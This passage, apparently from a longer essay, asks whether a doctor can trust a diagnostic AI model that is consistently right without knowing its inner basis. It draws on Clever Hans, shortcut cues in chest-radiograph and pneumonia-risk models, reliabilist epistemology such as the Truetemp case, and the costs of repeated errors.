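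Chen and colleagues also tested the network after removing each set of connections. Without the first set, it chose the right name only 46 percent of the time, slightly below chance. This is puzzling because the network still contained almost all of the second set, which scored 100 percent by itself. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or other parts of the network interfere with the second set unless the first is present. In both cases, a set that works in isolation may not work the same way inside the intact model. Chen and colleagues maintain that the different circuits coexist when the model runs normally. Their main experiment shows that several circuits can each do the task alone, but it is weaker evidence of how much each contributes when nothing is switched off.

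### From small models to the doctor's model

Nearly all the networks in these studies are small or old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, the Llama models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the taxi networks were trained only on Manhattan routes. The models that doctors use today are much larger, and no one can trace everything they do.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that the small cases show what this kind of network can learn, and that larger networks should be able to learn it too. They cite evidence that larger networks are, if anything, better at finding general solutions. This supports the possibility, but it doesn't show that a particular large model has a sound method for a particular disease. A larger network also doesn't necessarily use what it has learned better. Beckmann and colleagues trained a narrower taxi network on random walks, and it succeeded on 77.5 percent of rides with detours,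 compared with 63.1 percent for the larger one. The two networks' internal maps were about equally good, but the narrower network lost track of its location about a third as often.

Researchers can answer a question about one type of task without explaining the whole model. Some companies now include findings about features and circuits in the reports they publish with new models. A doctor who uses a model through a chat window can't run these experiments herself, so she depends on the company to choose the right tasks and report the failures.

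If her model answers without writing out any reasoning, a graph of one run would cover all twenty, because the network performs essentially the same computation each time it reads the same description, and the random choice of a token comes afterwards. Researchers would need a new graph for a patient with different findings. If the model reasons at length before it answers, each run produces different text, and they might need a new graph for every run.

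## Cases in which a consistent performer relied on the wrong cue

Like the film-review classifier that relied on actors' names, a horse and several medical models consistently did well by using cues that were useless or dangerous in other conditions. The usual tests all included these cues, so further success on those tests couldn't have revealed the problem.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, work with fractions, read, spell, name musical notes and give the day of the week for any date. Von Osten never charged admission, and Hans also answered questions from other people. In September 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a circus manager, a vet and several teachers, concluded that there was no trickery.

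The commission seems to have been right that nobody was cheating, but that didn't show that Hans could count. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who had assembled the commission, asked his assistant, Oskar Pfungst, to investigate. Pfungst knew of dogs that barked the answers to mathematical problems while staring at their masters' faces.

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes giving the horse the same kinds of problem both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so neither man knew the total. They then repeated the problem once both knew the answer.

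| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 100% of 8 | 0% of 8 |

Pfungst reported that, across all the tests, Hans got 90 to 100 percent right when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10 percent when the questioner didn't. The apparent exception was questions about dates, where Hans got 4 of 14 right, but the horse's keeper was present and said afterwards that he had known those four answers.

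Hans also had to see the questioner. He got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see past the large blinders he wore, but 2 of 35 when they hid the questioner completely.

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and the horse, Hans, began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten jerked his head up slightly, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners did the same without realising it. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans answered 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind had similar results.

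Even the mistakes that Hans the horse made had looked like a pupil's counting errors. If the questioner moved a moment too late, Hans tapped one extra time.

Von Osten had done experiments too, and they misled him. He thought that Hans could hear him silently thinking the question. When he blocked the path of the supposed sound, Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong, and when he left it open, Hans got all 28 right. Pfungst repeated these tests and got correct answers even with the path blocked. He concluded that von Osten's results came from autosuggestion, so von Osten was probably signalling the answers that his theory predicted.

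A test that only partly removes a cue can also mislead. The blinders von Osten first supplied for the horse Hans were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72 percent of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see the questioner, which raised the horse's apparent accuracy without that cue to about 53 percent.

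Hans had passed tests in arithmetic, reading, spelling and music, so the varied questions recommended in earlier sections would not have exposed him. The same cue worked in every subject, as long as the questioner knew the answer. Sums that nobody else could answer were much better evidence. If a horse that could add would get 94 percent of them right, and a horse that read people would get 10 percent right by luck, each wrong answer is 15 times as likely (0.90/0.06) to come from a horse that reads people as from one that can add. Hans got 28 of the 31 sums wrong.

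A doctor can give a language model a similar cue by writing that she suspects preeclampsia, or by mentioning only the findings that point to it. She could rule this out by having a colleague who doesn't know what she suspects write the description.

### Chest radiographs

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a neural network on chest radiographs from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. On new radiographs from the same systems, the network's AUROC, the chance of ranking a radiograph with pneumonia above one without it, was 0.931.

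One reason for doubt was that about 34 percent of the Mount Sinai radiographs showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of those from NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than any NIH patient scored 0.861.

This score follows from the mix of hospitals in the test set. About 92 percent of the radiographs with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of those without it came from NIH. Given a random pair, one with pneumonia and one without, the rule ranks them correctly in 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74 percent of cases. In another 25 percent, both radiographs come from the same hospital, and each of these ties counts as half, which brings the total to about 0.86.

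A network could use this rule only if it could recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do that, and it correctly labelled more than 99.9 percent of the images from each of the two hospital systems. It used the small metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, but most other regions of the image could also be used to identify the hospital.

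The researchers then tested the pneumonia network on radiographs from a third system, in Indiana, where knowing the hospital did not help tell patients apart. Its score fell from 0.931 to 0.815. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. These scores are well above 0.5, so the network had probably learned something about pneumonia, but the hospital cue had made it look much better than it was.

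The best evidence that the network used the cue comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied the cue's strength. They trained networks on groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 percent and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
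|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did at the original hospitals, but they did no better in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana radiographs showed pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise and their apparent decline could be due to chance. The rise at the original hospitals is much more certain.

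Zech and colleagues used the natural data to compare the networks' accuracy at familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. Accuracy was clearly lower at the unfamiliar hospitals in only three of the five comparisons.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest radiographs with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source and negative images from another, so the networks could use any difference between the sources as a cue. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data assembled in the same way. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

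The researchers mapped which parts of each image most influenced the network's result. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left-right markers or the edges of the image. The researchers then swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without it. For the image without COVID-19, the network's odds of the disease rose by a factor of about a million. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The exact factor means little because this was a single pair of images, but a marker that shows left and right should have no effect on the result.

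Even tests on images from new hospitals may not have exposed every wrong cue. DeGrave and colleagues found that the position of a patient's shoulders affected the networks' results, and that shoulder position also differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in images from new hospitals, which would help them predict COVID-19 if more men than women had it. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. That is plausible, but they showed only that some cues carry over to new hospitals, and did not measure how much of the performance that remained there depended on those cues.

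### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The Indiana test worked because the hospital cue was useless there. A cue can also be dangerous when it holds everywhere. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from the 1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, their AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a weight.

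The doubt came from a different program, which learned rules that people could read. One of its rules was that patients with asthma were less likely to die from pneumonia. Doctors would expect the opposite, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die matched the records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The records therefore showed how often they die with intensive care, but to decide whom to send home, the hospital needed to know how often they would die without it.

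Suppose that 5 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, 25 percent would die if sent home, and 11 percent of all pneumonia patients die. A model trained on these patients' records predicts a 5 percent risk for a patient with asthma and places her in the low-risk group. That prediction is correct if she receives intensive care, but if the hospital sends her home because of it, her risk rises to 25 percent.

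Testing the model on more patients from the same records wouldn't reveal the danger, because the asthma patients among them also went to intensive care, so the asthma rule would still appear accurate. Testing elsewhere might not help either, because the same pattern would appear at any hospital that treated asthma patients the same way.

Whether the rule is a mistake depends on how it is used. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that such a model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know what will happen under normal care, but needs repair before it guides treatment.

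The researchers never tried the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because they could see its weight for asthma and change it, even though it was less accurate and had learned the same pattern.

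Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up separate scores for each fact about a patient, and for some pairs of facts, so a doctor can inspect and delete any score. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.843. It too scored asthma as lowering the risk of death, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for similar reasons. Deleting the asthma score should make the model safer for deciding on treatment, but would probably make it slightly less accurate on the records, because the patients with asthma in them did die less often.

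This case is strong evidence that a model can predict accurately and still be unsafe to follow. It is weaker evidence about neural networks than people sometimes suppose. Nobody looked inside the networks to confirm that they used asthma in this way, and no patient was harmed.

### Models trained without labels

The radiograph and asthma models learned from examples labeled with the right answer. For many newer systems, developers start with a *foundation model*, a general model trained on a large collection of data without such labels, and adapt it to particular tasks. If the foundation model relies on a wrong cue, every system built on it may do so too.

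Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for this problem in several image models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). One was PubMedCLIP, which had learned from medical images and their captions. The researchers used it to build a COVID-19 detector, again with images from two sources. The detector's accuracy was 88.6 percent, averaged over patients with and without the disease.

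That figure combined very different results from the two sources. The detector was right about every image from NIH, all of which were negative. The other source included both positive and negative patients, and there the detector wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative images (40 percent). The rate is imprecise because the sample is small, but it is far too high for a diagnostic test.

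To find the cause, the researchers used a method that shows which parts of two images lead a model to treat them as similar. PubMedCLIP matched pairs of COVID-19 radiographs by the writing on them. The general-purpose model CLIP similarly matched photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every picture in a test on types of truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. They then removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy on the pictures with the logo returned to 85.0 percent.

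They also studied a simple model that inspects photographs of factory products for defects. It had learned what products without defects look like and flagged anything too different from them. It missed only 4 percent of defective products, but the researchers found that it relied partly on very fine detail across the whole image, including the background. When they switched to a method of shrinking the photographs that improved image quality by smoothing out such detail, the model missed 26 percent. Blurring the images before the model processed them made it much less sensitive to the change in method.

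Developers usually test a model on a held-back part of their data, but this would not have revealed these cues because that part contains the same writing, logos and fine detail as the rest. Comparing scores by source would have exposed the problem with the COVID-19 detector, but only if the developers knew where each image came from. Methods now exist for finding which cues a model uses, and Kauffmann and colleagues show that developers can sometimes remove a cue once they have found it. They did not study how many developers use these methods. They tested only image models but expect the approach to work for language models too.

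### What case reports can show

These cases prove that a performer can be consistently right for the wrong reason, though a single clear case would be enough to prove it. They don't show how often this happens, because people don't choose at random which models to investigate and write about.

Researchers rarely write papers about models that work for ordinary reasons, which can make reliance on wrong cues look more common than it is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 successful models rely on a wrong cue, and that researchers publish reports on 40 percent of those 50 but only 2 percent of the other 950. They would publish 20 reports of wrong cues and 19 of sound models. Someone who read only these reports would think that about half of all successful models relied on a wrong cue, when the true figure was 5 percent.

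There is also a bias toward undercounting, so the published cases don't set an upper limit on the true rate either. Researchers can report a wrong cue only after they find it, and they have little reason to look while the cue keeps working. Before Pfungst's tests, for example, anyone counting successes would have included Hans.

Studies that check several models or datasets in the same way are better evidence of how often models rely on wrong cues, though the existing ones are small. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every model it examined sometimes relied on wrong cues, each in its own way. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) searched four collections of COVID-19 radiographs for cues such as sharpness and contrast. It found them in the collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in the three that medical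 professionals had curated. Careful data collection may therefore prevent some of these problems, but four collections are too few to establish this, and a search for particular cues can miss others.

None of these studies tested a language model that diagnoses patients from written descriptions. The doctor has good reason to think her model might rely on a wrong cue, but she can't determine from these studies whether the probability is 5 percent or 60 percent.

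## Whether to trust a reliable source whose inner basis is unknown

Suppose the doctor's model diagnosed several hundred patients over the past year, and later tests confirmed nearly all of the diagnoses, but nobody knows how the model reached them. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, argued about sources like this long before language models existed. Their best-known examples are about people who have such a source inside their own heads.

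### Norman and Truetemp

In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day his clairvoyance makes him believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. He simply finds himself with the belief, without seeing or hearing anything unusual. BonJour thinks Norman isn't justified in holding it.

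Keith Lehrer's 1990 example uses a device instead of a power. In *Theory of Knowledge*, he describes a surgeon who implants an accurate thermometer and a small computer in the head of a man called Truetemp. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* quotes the passage. The device makes Truetemp think of the correct temperature. He doesn't know the device is there, is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, and never checks a thermometer. He thinks the temperature is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know this, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are reliable.

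Both examples are objections to *process reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that produces mostly true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman reasoned that perception, memory and good reasoning justify beliefs, while wishful thinking and confused reasoning don't, apparently because the first group usually leads to the truth. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. This fits ordinary cases well, since a child can know there is a dog in the room without knowing anything about eyes.

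Some reliabilists accept that Truetemp knows the temperature. Goldman preferred to explain why Norman might not be justified. He suggested that a belief loses its justification if the person could have used another reliable process that would have led him to give it up. It isn't clear that this helps. A thermometer would have confirmed Truetemp's belief, although reflecting on how strange his thoughts were might have led him to doubt them.

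Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs by using mental lists of good and bad processes. Clairvoyance resembles things on most people's bad list, such as extrasensory perception, so they judge Norman's belief unjustified even though his power is reliable in the story. This explains their judgment but doesn't show that it is correct. Jack Lyons agreed that Norman's belief is unjustified but argued that this depends on where the power came from. He imagined Nyrmoon, an alien whose whole species is naturally clairvoyant, and thought that Nyrmoon's beliefs would be justified even if he had never considered whether his power was reliable.

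The verdict on Truetemp also seems less stable than Lehrer assumed. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature if they had first considered a clear case of knowledge. James Beebe argues in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* that Lehrer leaves out so much about Truetemp's situation that readers fill the gaps with mistaken assumptions. Both points weaken the example as evidence against reliabilism, but they don't show that reliabilism is true.

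### An observer who has checked

Truetemp and Norman have never checked their beliefs. Suppose Truetemp's wife has also never heard of the device, but has compared 200 of his statements about the temperature with a thermometer and found them all correct. If he were wrong at least 1.5 percent of the time, the chance of 200 correct statements in a row would be less than 5 percent. When he next tells her it is 104 degrees, she has good evidence that he is right.

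BonJour's and Lehrer's objections don't apply to her, because she can give a reason for trusting the source. Reliabilists can agree that her belief is justified, since generalising from many varied checks is a reliable process. She may therefore know the temperature from what her husband tells her, even if he doesn't know it himself. If she showed him her results, he would have the same reason to believe his own thoughts.

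A doctor who has compared a model's diagnoses with later test results is in the wife's position. A doctor who trusts the model because its answers sound right is closer to Truetemp, though she at least knows that the answers come from a machine. So the dispute over whether Truetemp has knowledge matters less to her than whether anyone has checked the model against independent evidence.

Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen gave an example of a check that isn't independent. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and from this she concludes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she decides that the gauge is reliable. She has never looked in the tank, and she would have reached the same conclusion if the needle had been stuck.

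If the doctor assumed that each "preeclampsia" was correct and counted twenty successes, she would be making Roxanne's mistake. Several philosophers object to reasoning like Roxanne's because it could never have produced evidence against the gauge. Asking the model twenty times is a slightly better test, because the answers could have disagreed, but a model that made the same error every time would still pass.

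### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors trust some drugs because of their record alone. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody can fully explain why it helps. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, uses such examples to argue that medicine shouldn't require explanations for AI that it doesn't require for drugs.

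The demand London opposes goes back to the *expert systems* of earlier decades, programs that gave advice by applying knowledge specialists had written down. Their designers wanted them to justify their advice by citing causal relationships in the subject and principles for acting on them. London doubts that medicine can generally meet this standard. Doctors' causal theories are often incomplete or wrong, and a treatment that makes sense in theory can still fail in a trial. He thinks careful testing of accuracy is a better guide than a plausible explanation where causal knowledge is poor.

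The comparison with lithium is a good argument against rejecting a model only because nobody can explain it, but testing a model is less straightforward than testing a drug. Every lithium tablet contains the same substance, and researchers can test it on patients from the group they intend to treat. A chatbot receives different text each time, from users who may ask it almost anything, and its developer may soon replace it. A model's results on exam questions don't justify using it on patients, just as trials of lithium for bipolar disorder don't justify giving it for headaches.

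Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She argues that people usually want to interpret a model for some further purpose, such as making sure that its results are justified or that it doesn't discriminate, and that they can often achieve that purpose in other ways. Queloz and Beckmann count her among the "indifferentists", who think that a model's inner workings don't matter much as long as it produces the right outputs.

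### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations. A simulation of an epidemic may go through more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such a process *epistemically opaque*, meaning that a person doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. If scientists had to check every step, they could never justifiably believe the results.

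Durán and Formanek reply that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, a view they call *computational reliabilism*. Unlike Goldman, they hold that a researcher who relies on a particular test to show that a simulation is reliable must also be able to give reasons for trusting that test. Otherwise, a hidden fault could undermine the whole chain of reasons. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated might place its inhabitants with a random-number generator that isn't random. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain should end.

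They identify four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The table compares how each works for a simulation and for the doctor's model.

| Source of evidence | For a simulation | For a language model that diagnoses patients |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program solves its equations correctly, and compare its results with measurements | Nobody wrote equations for the diagnosis, so researchers can only compare the answers with confirmed diagnoses |
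| Robustness analysis | See whether several different models give the same result | Other language models may share the same errors |
| History of successes and failures | Use methods that have worked before | The history may belong to earlier versions of the model |
| Expert knowledge | Draw on the judgement of the people who built and use the simulation | Doctors can judge the answers, but few of them know how the model works |

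Durán and Formanek think that the first source is usually the strongest and that expert knowledge by itself is weak. A language model lacks half of that first source, so the case for trusting it rests mostly on the comparison with confirmed diagnoses.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He defines reliability as a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't occurred yet, so it is more than a good record. People trust a microscope partly because its makers used the laws of optics and because trained scientists can dispute what they see through it. He therefore looks for three types of evidence: good technical performance, a sound connection with scientific knowledge, and acceptance by scientists and others after testing and debate.

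Durán illustrates the need for the second type with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals from their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network reached an AUROC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, it was right only 48 percent of the time, which suggested that it hadn't just memorised the photographs. Durán still thinks that the network's output couldn't justify believing that someone was a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network took no account of these.

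Durán's verdict is surely right, but it's harder to justify by reliability alone than he suggests. If the network could pick out people with convictions in any new set of photographs, its results would be mostly true, however little it drew on criminology. A better justification is that the network probably wouldn't score as well on new photographs. Durán wonders in a footnote whether it would do as well on a larger and more varied test. The two groups of photographs might differ in ways unrelated to crime, just as the radiographs from two hospitals differed in their metal markers.

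Scientific knowledge can then give us reason to suspect that a good score is misleading. Inspecting the network could do the same, although Durán doubts that it could justify the network's results. He accepts in another footnote that a defender of inspection might use it to show that the network ignored everything relevant to criminality.

Under this version of the theory, the doctor needs evidence about how developers collected the data, which tests they ran and whether independent researchers repeated those tests. She doesn't need to understand the model's internal workings, but the fact that it has usually been right isn't enough to justify trusting it.

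### Which patients count as similar

A record covers past patients, so the doctor has to decide which of them are similar enough to her new patient for their results to apply. Reliabilists face a general version of this question, called the *generality problem*. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types, and each type may have a different success rate. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman doubt that reliabilists can find a principled way to choose among them.

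Suppose that the model has diagnosed 1,000 patients and the doctor can sort them in three ways.

| Group of past patients | Correct diagnoses | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 93% to 96% |
| Pregnant patients | 170 of 200 (85%) | 79% to 90% |
| Pregnant patients with a history of gallstones | 6 of 10 (60%) | 26% to 88% |

If the new patient is pregnant and has a history of gallstones, she belongs to all three groups. The narrowest group resembles her most but is too small to give a reliable rate. The widest group gives a precise rate, but most of its patients differ from her in ways that matter. Some philosophers reply that every theory of justification has to deal with this problem. That may be true, but it doesn't help the doctor choose which rate to use.

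Queloz and Beckmann argue that the clinician may be unable to choose which part of the model's record to judge it by. She consulted the model because the case was unusual. Which earlier patients are relevantly similar depends on what is causing this patient's symptoms, which she is trying to find out. She should look at the model's record on preeclampsia if that is the cause, or its record on gallstones in pregnancy if the cause is gallstones.

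The same difficulty arises when the doctor and the model disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers the proposal that a doctor should defer to the model if it is more reliable than she is, and concludes that computational reliabilism can't yet settle such disagreements. Comparing overall reliability can easily mislead. If the model is right for 95 percent of all patients and the doctor for 90 percent, she seems to have good reason to defer. But if she is right for 93 percent of pregnant patients and the model for 85 percent, she should be less willing to defer when the patient is pregnant.

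The paper is mainly about how models change when developers update them. After an update, the doctor also has to decide whether the new version is similar enough to the old one for the old one's record to apply. The patients can change too, for instance when a hospital begins to serve a different town.

Moving a model to another country can have the same effect. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. Despite its reported success in the United States, only a fraction of its recommendations in South Korea and Denmark matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best. The doctors could have been mistaken or followed different guidelines, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the recommendations were wrong. IBM had also reportedly exaggerated the system's earlier success. But a hospital in Denmark couldn't rely on the American record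 alone.

The doctor could ask the model to explain why its diagnosis fits this patient. The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished *lovely* explanations, which are simple and satisfying, from *likely* ones, which are probably true. Chacón Sartori warns that language models learn to write text that people find compelling, so they may be better at lovely explanations than at likely ones. An explanation can still help if it points to something she can check, such as protein in the patient's urine.

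### The reintroduction argument

Queloz and Beckmann use the problem of similar cases in a larger argument against both the indifferentists and the deflationists, who reject talk of understanding in language models. They call it the *reintroduction argument* because it is meant to show that people who avoid the concept of understanding end up bringing it back under another name. It can be set out in five steps:

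1. The doctor has to separate outputs she can trust from outputs she can't.
2. A mathematical description of the model doesn't help, because the same description covers its good and bad diagnoses.
3. A record doesn't help enough either. Two models can both score 95 percent on a test although only one of them deserves trust, and the doctor may not know which past cases resemble the new one.
4. She therefore needs to know about something in the model that persists from one case to the next and makes it likely to succeed.
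5. When she asks what that could be, she will ask whether the model responds to the real causes of the disease, copes with new cases, gives answers that fit together or has found an underlying rule. These are the features that philosophers use to define understanding.

A deflationist might answer that the doctor only needs to distinguish good pattern-matching from bad. Queloz and Beckmann reply that "good" would have to mean something like "sensitive to how the disease works and not just to superficial cues". They think anyone who draws this distinction and trusts the model accordingly is already using the concept of understanding.

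The third step is the easiest to challenge. A hospital could measure the model's error rate for each type of case and publish the results. The doctor would look up the rate for her patient's type of case and trust the model if the rate was low enough, without asking what the model understands.

Sorting patients into types could work better than Queloz and Beckmann's argument suggests. The hospital can sort them by what the doctor knows before the diagnosis, such as pregnancy, blood pressure and the location of the pain, rather than by the disease they turn out to have. The doctor can then identify a patient's type without knowing the diagnosis. If the hospital also checks a random sample of the model's diagnoses of its own current patients, it can estimate how often the model is wrong there without deciding which patients at other hospitals are similar.

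Estimating an error rate for each type of patient is difficult because ten yes-or-no findings produce 2^10, or 1,024, types. To estimate an error rate of about 10 percent to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 140 patients of each type, or more than 140,000 altogether. Some combinations of findings are so rare that the hospital might see only one such patient in ten years.

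To combine types, the hospital would have to decide which differences matter. Medical knowledge can help identify the differences that affect the disease. For example, a doctor can safely group patients with different eye colours. But the model might make mistakes because of something unrelated to the disease, such as the order of the findings or the format of the notes. Two patients who look identical to a doctor could then be very different cases for the model. To know whether she can group them, the doctor needs to know what the model responds to, which is a fact about its internal basis.

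Validated error rates are therefore good enough for many decisions, but not all. A hospital can use them to decide whether to use the model for common types of patient, as long as it keeps checking. They help much less with an unusual patient, the case Queloz and Beckmann have in mind. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similar middle position, arguing that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that the models work on new patients, or for doctors to make good decisions with them.

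Even for the unusual patient, the doctor may not need the concept of *understanding*. To find out whether a thermometer works below freezing, she could ask what liquid is inside it. She would be asking about a lasting cause of its reliability, not about what it understands. A deflationist could treat the model the same way and speak only of the range over which its mechanisms work.

Queloz and Beckmann would probably answer that a thermometer tracks one quantity, while a model that diagnoses patients has to track the ways many causes and symptoms depend on one another. A full account of what makes something this complex reliable would look very much like an account of understanding. This seems right if understanding just means having what they call sound circuitry, the internal machinery that matches the structure of a subject. A follower of Searle would say that understanding is something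 more. So the argument shows that the doctor can have good reason to care about the model's internal basis, but she doesn't have to call a good basis "understanding".

Even if she needs this information, she may not be able to get it. Queloz and Beckmann accept that users who can't inspect a model's internals have to rely on behavioural tests, which provide only hints. Often she can avoid the problem by checking the diagnosis instead of the model. A urine test for protein costs little, and the result is useful regardless of how the model came to suggest preeclampsia.

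### The cost of repeated errors

An error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide whether to admit 1,000 pneumonia patients or send them home, and expects the model to be wrong 5 percent of the time. The errors could be *scattered*, with each patient having an independent 5 percent chance of a wrong decision. They could all fall on *one group*, with the model wrongly sending home all 50 patients with asthma and being right about everyone else. Or they could come from a *shared fault*, such as a 5 percent chance that a bad update makes every decision wrong.

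Suppose that each of the first 100 errors does one unit of harm, because the hospital has enough staff to call back the patients affected, and that each further error does five units.

| | Scattered errors | Errors in one group | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Number of errors the hospital is likely to see | About 36 to 64 | 50 | Usually 0, otherwise 1,000 |
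| Expected errors if the model decides by a vote of three runs | About 7 | 50 | 50 |
| Expected cost | 50 | 50 | 230 |

The shared fault has a higher expected harm because it produces more errors at once than the hospital can handle. If it occurs, the harm is 100 + 900 × 5, or 4,600 units, so a 5 percent chance of it gives an expected harm of 230. If every error did the same harm, all three patterns would have the same expected harm. Repeated errors are therefore worse when harm grows faster than the number of mistakes, but not always. This is a particular concern when many hospitals use the same model.

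A majority vote of three runs helps only with scattered errors, because other errors repeat in every run. If each run has a 5 percent chance of a scattered error, the vote is wrong when at least two runs are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent.

Errors concentrated in one group can also do more harm to each person affected. A patient with asthma who gets pneumonia five times would receive the wrong decision every time. If the errors were scattered across all patients, the chance of five wrong decisions in a row would be about one in three million. Because all the errors fall on people with asthma, the model may be useless or dangerous for them even if its average error rate is low.

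Repeated errors are, however, easier to correct once someone has found the pattern. The hospital could have a doctor review the 50 asthma patients and use the model's decisions for the other 950. To find 50 scattered errors, doctors would have to review all 1,000 decisions. If they review 20 decisions at random, they have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one error in either case, but if the errors are all in one group, finding one could lead them to the rest.

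The advantage depends on checking the decisions against something outside the model, since asking it again would only repeat the error.

### How people respond to consistent machines

People seem to be more forgiving of a machine whose faults are constant. In experiments that Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray published in 1996, people ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and could control the flow themselves or leave it to an automatic pump. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. A small fault with unpredictable effects could reduce trust more than a large but constant one. Participants used the pump more and monitored it less when they trusted it.

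It was reasonable for the plant's operators to mind a constant fault less, because they could see the error in the flow and compensate for it. If a pump always delivers 10 percent too little, an operator can ask for more and get the right amount. But a doctor usually can't see that a diagnosis is wrong when the model gives it. If she responds to the model's consistency as the operators did, she will trust it more and check it less without being able to compensate for its errors.

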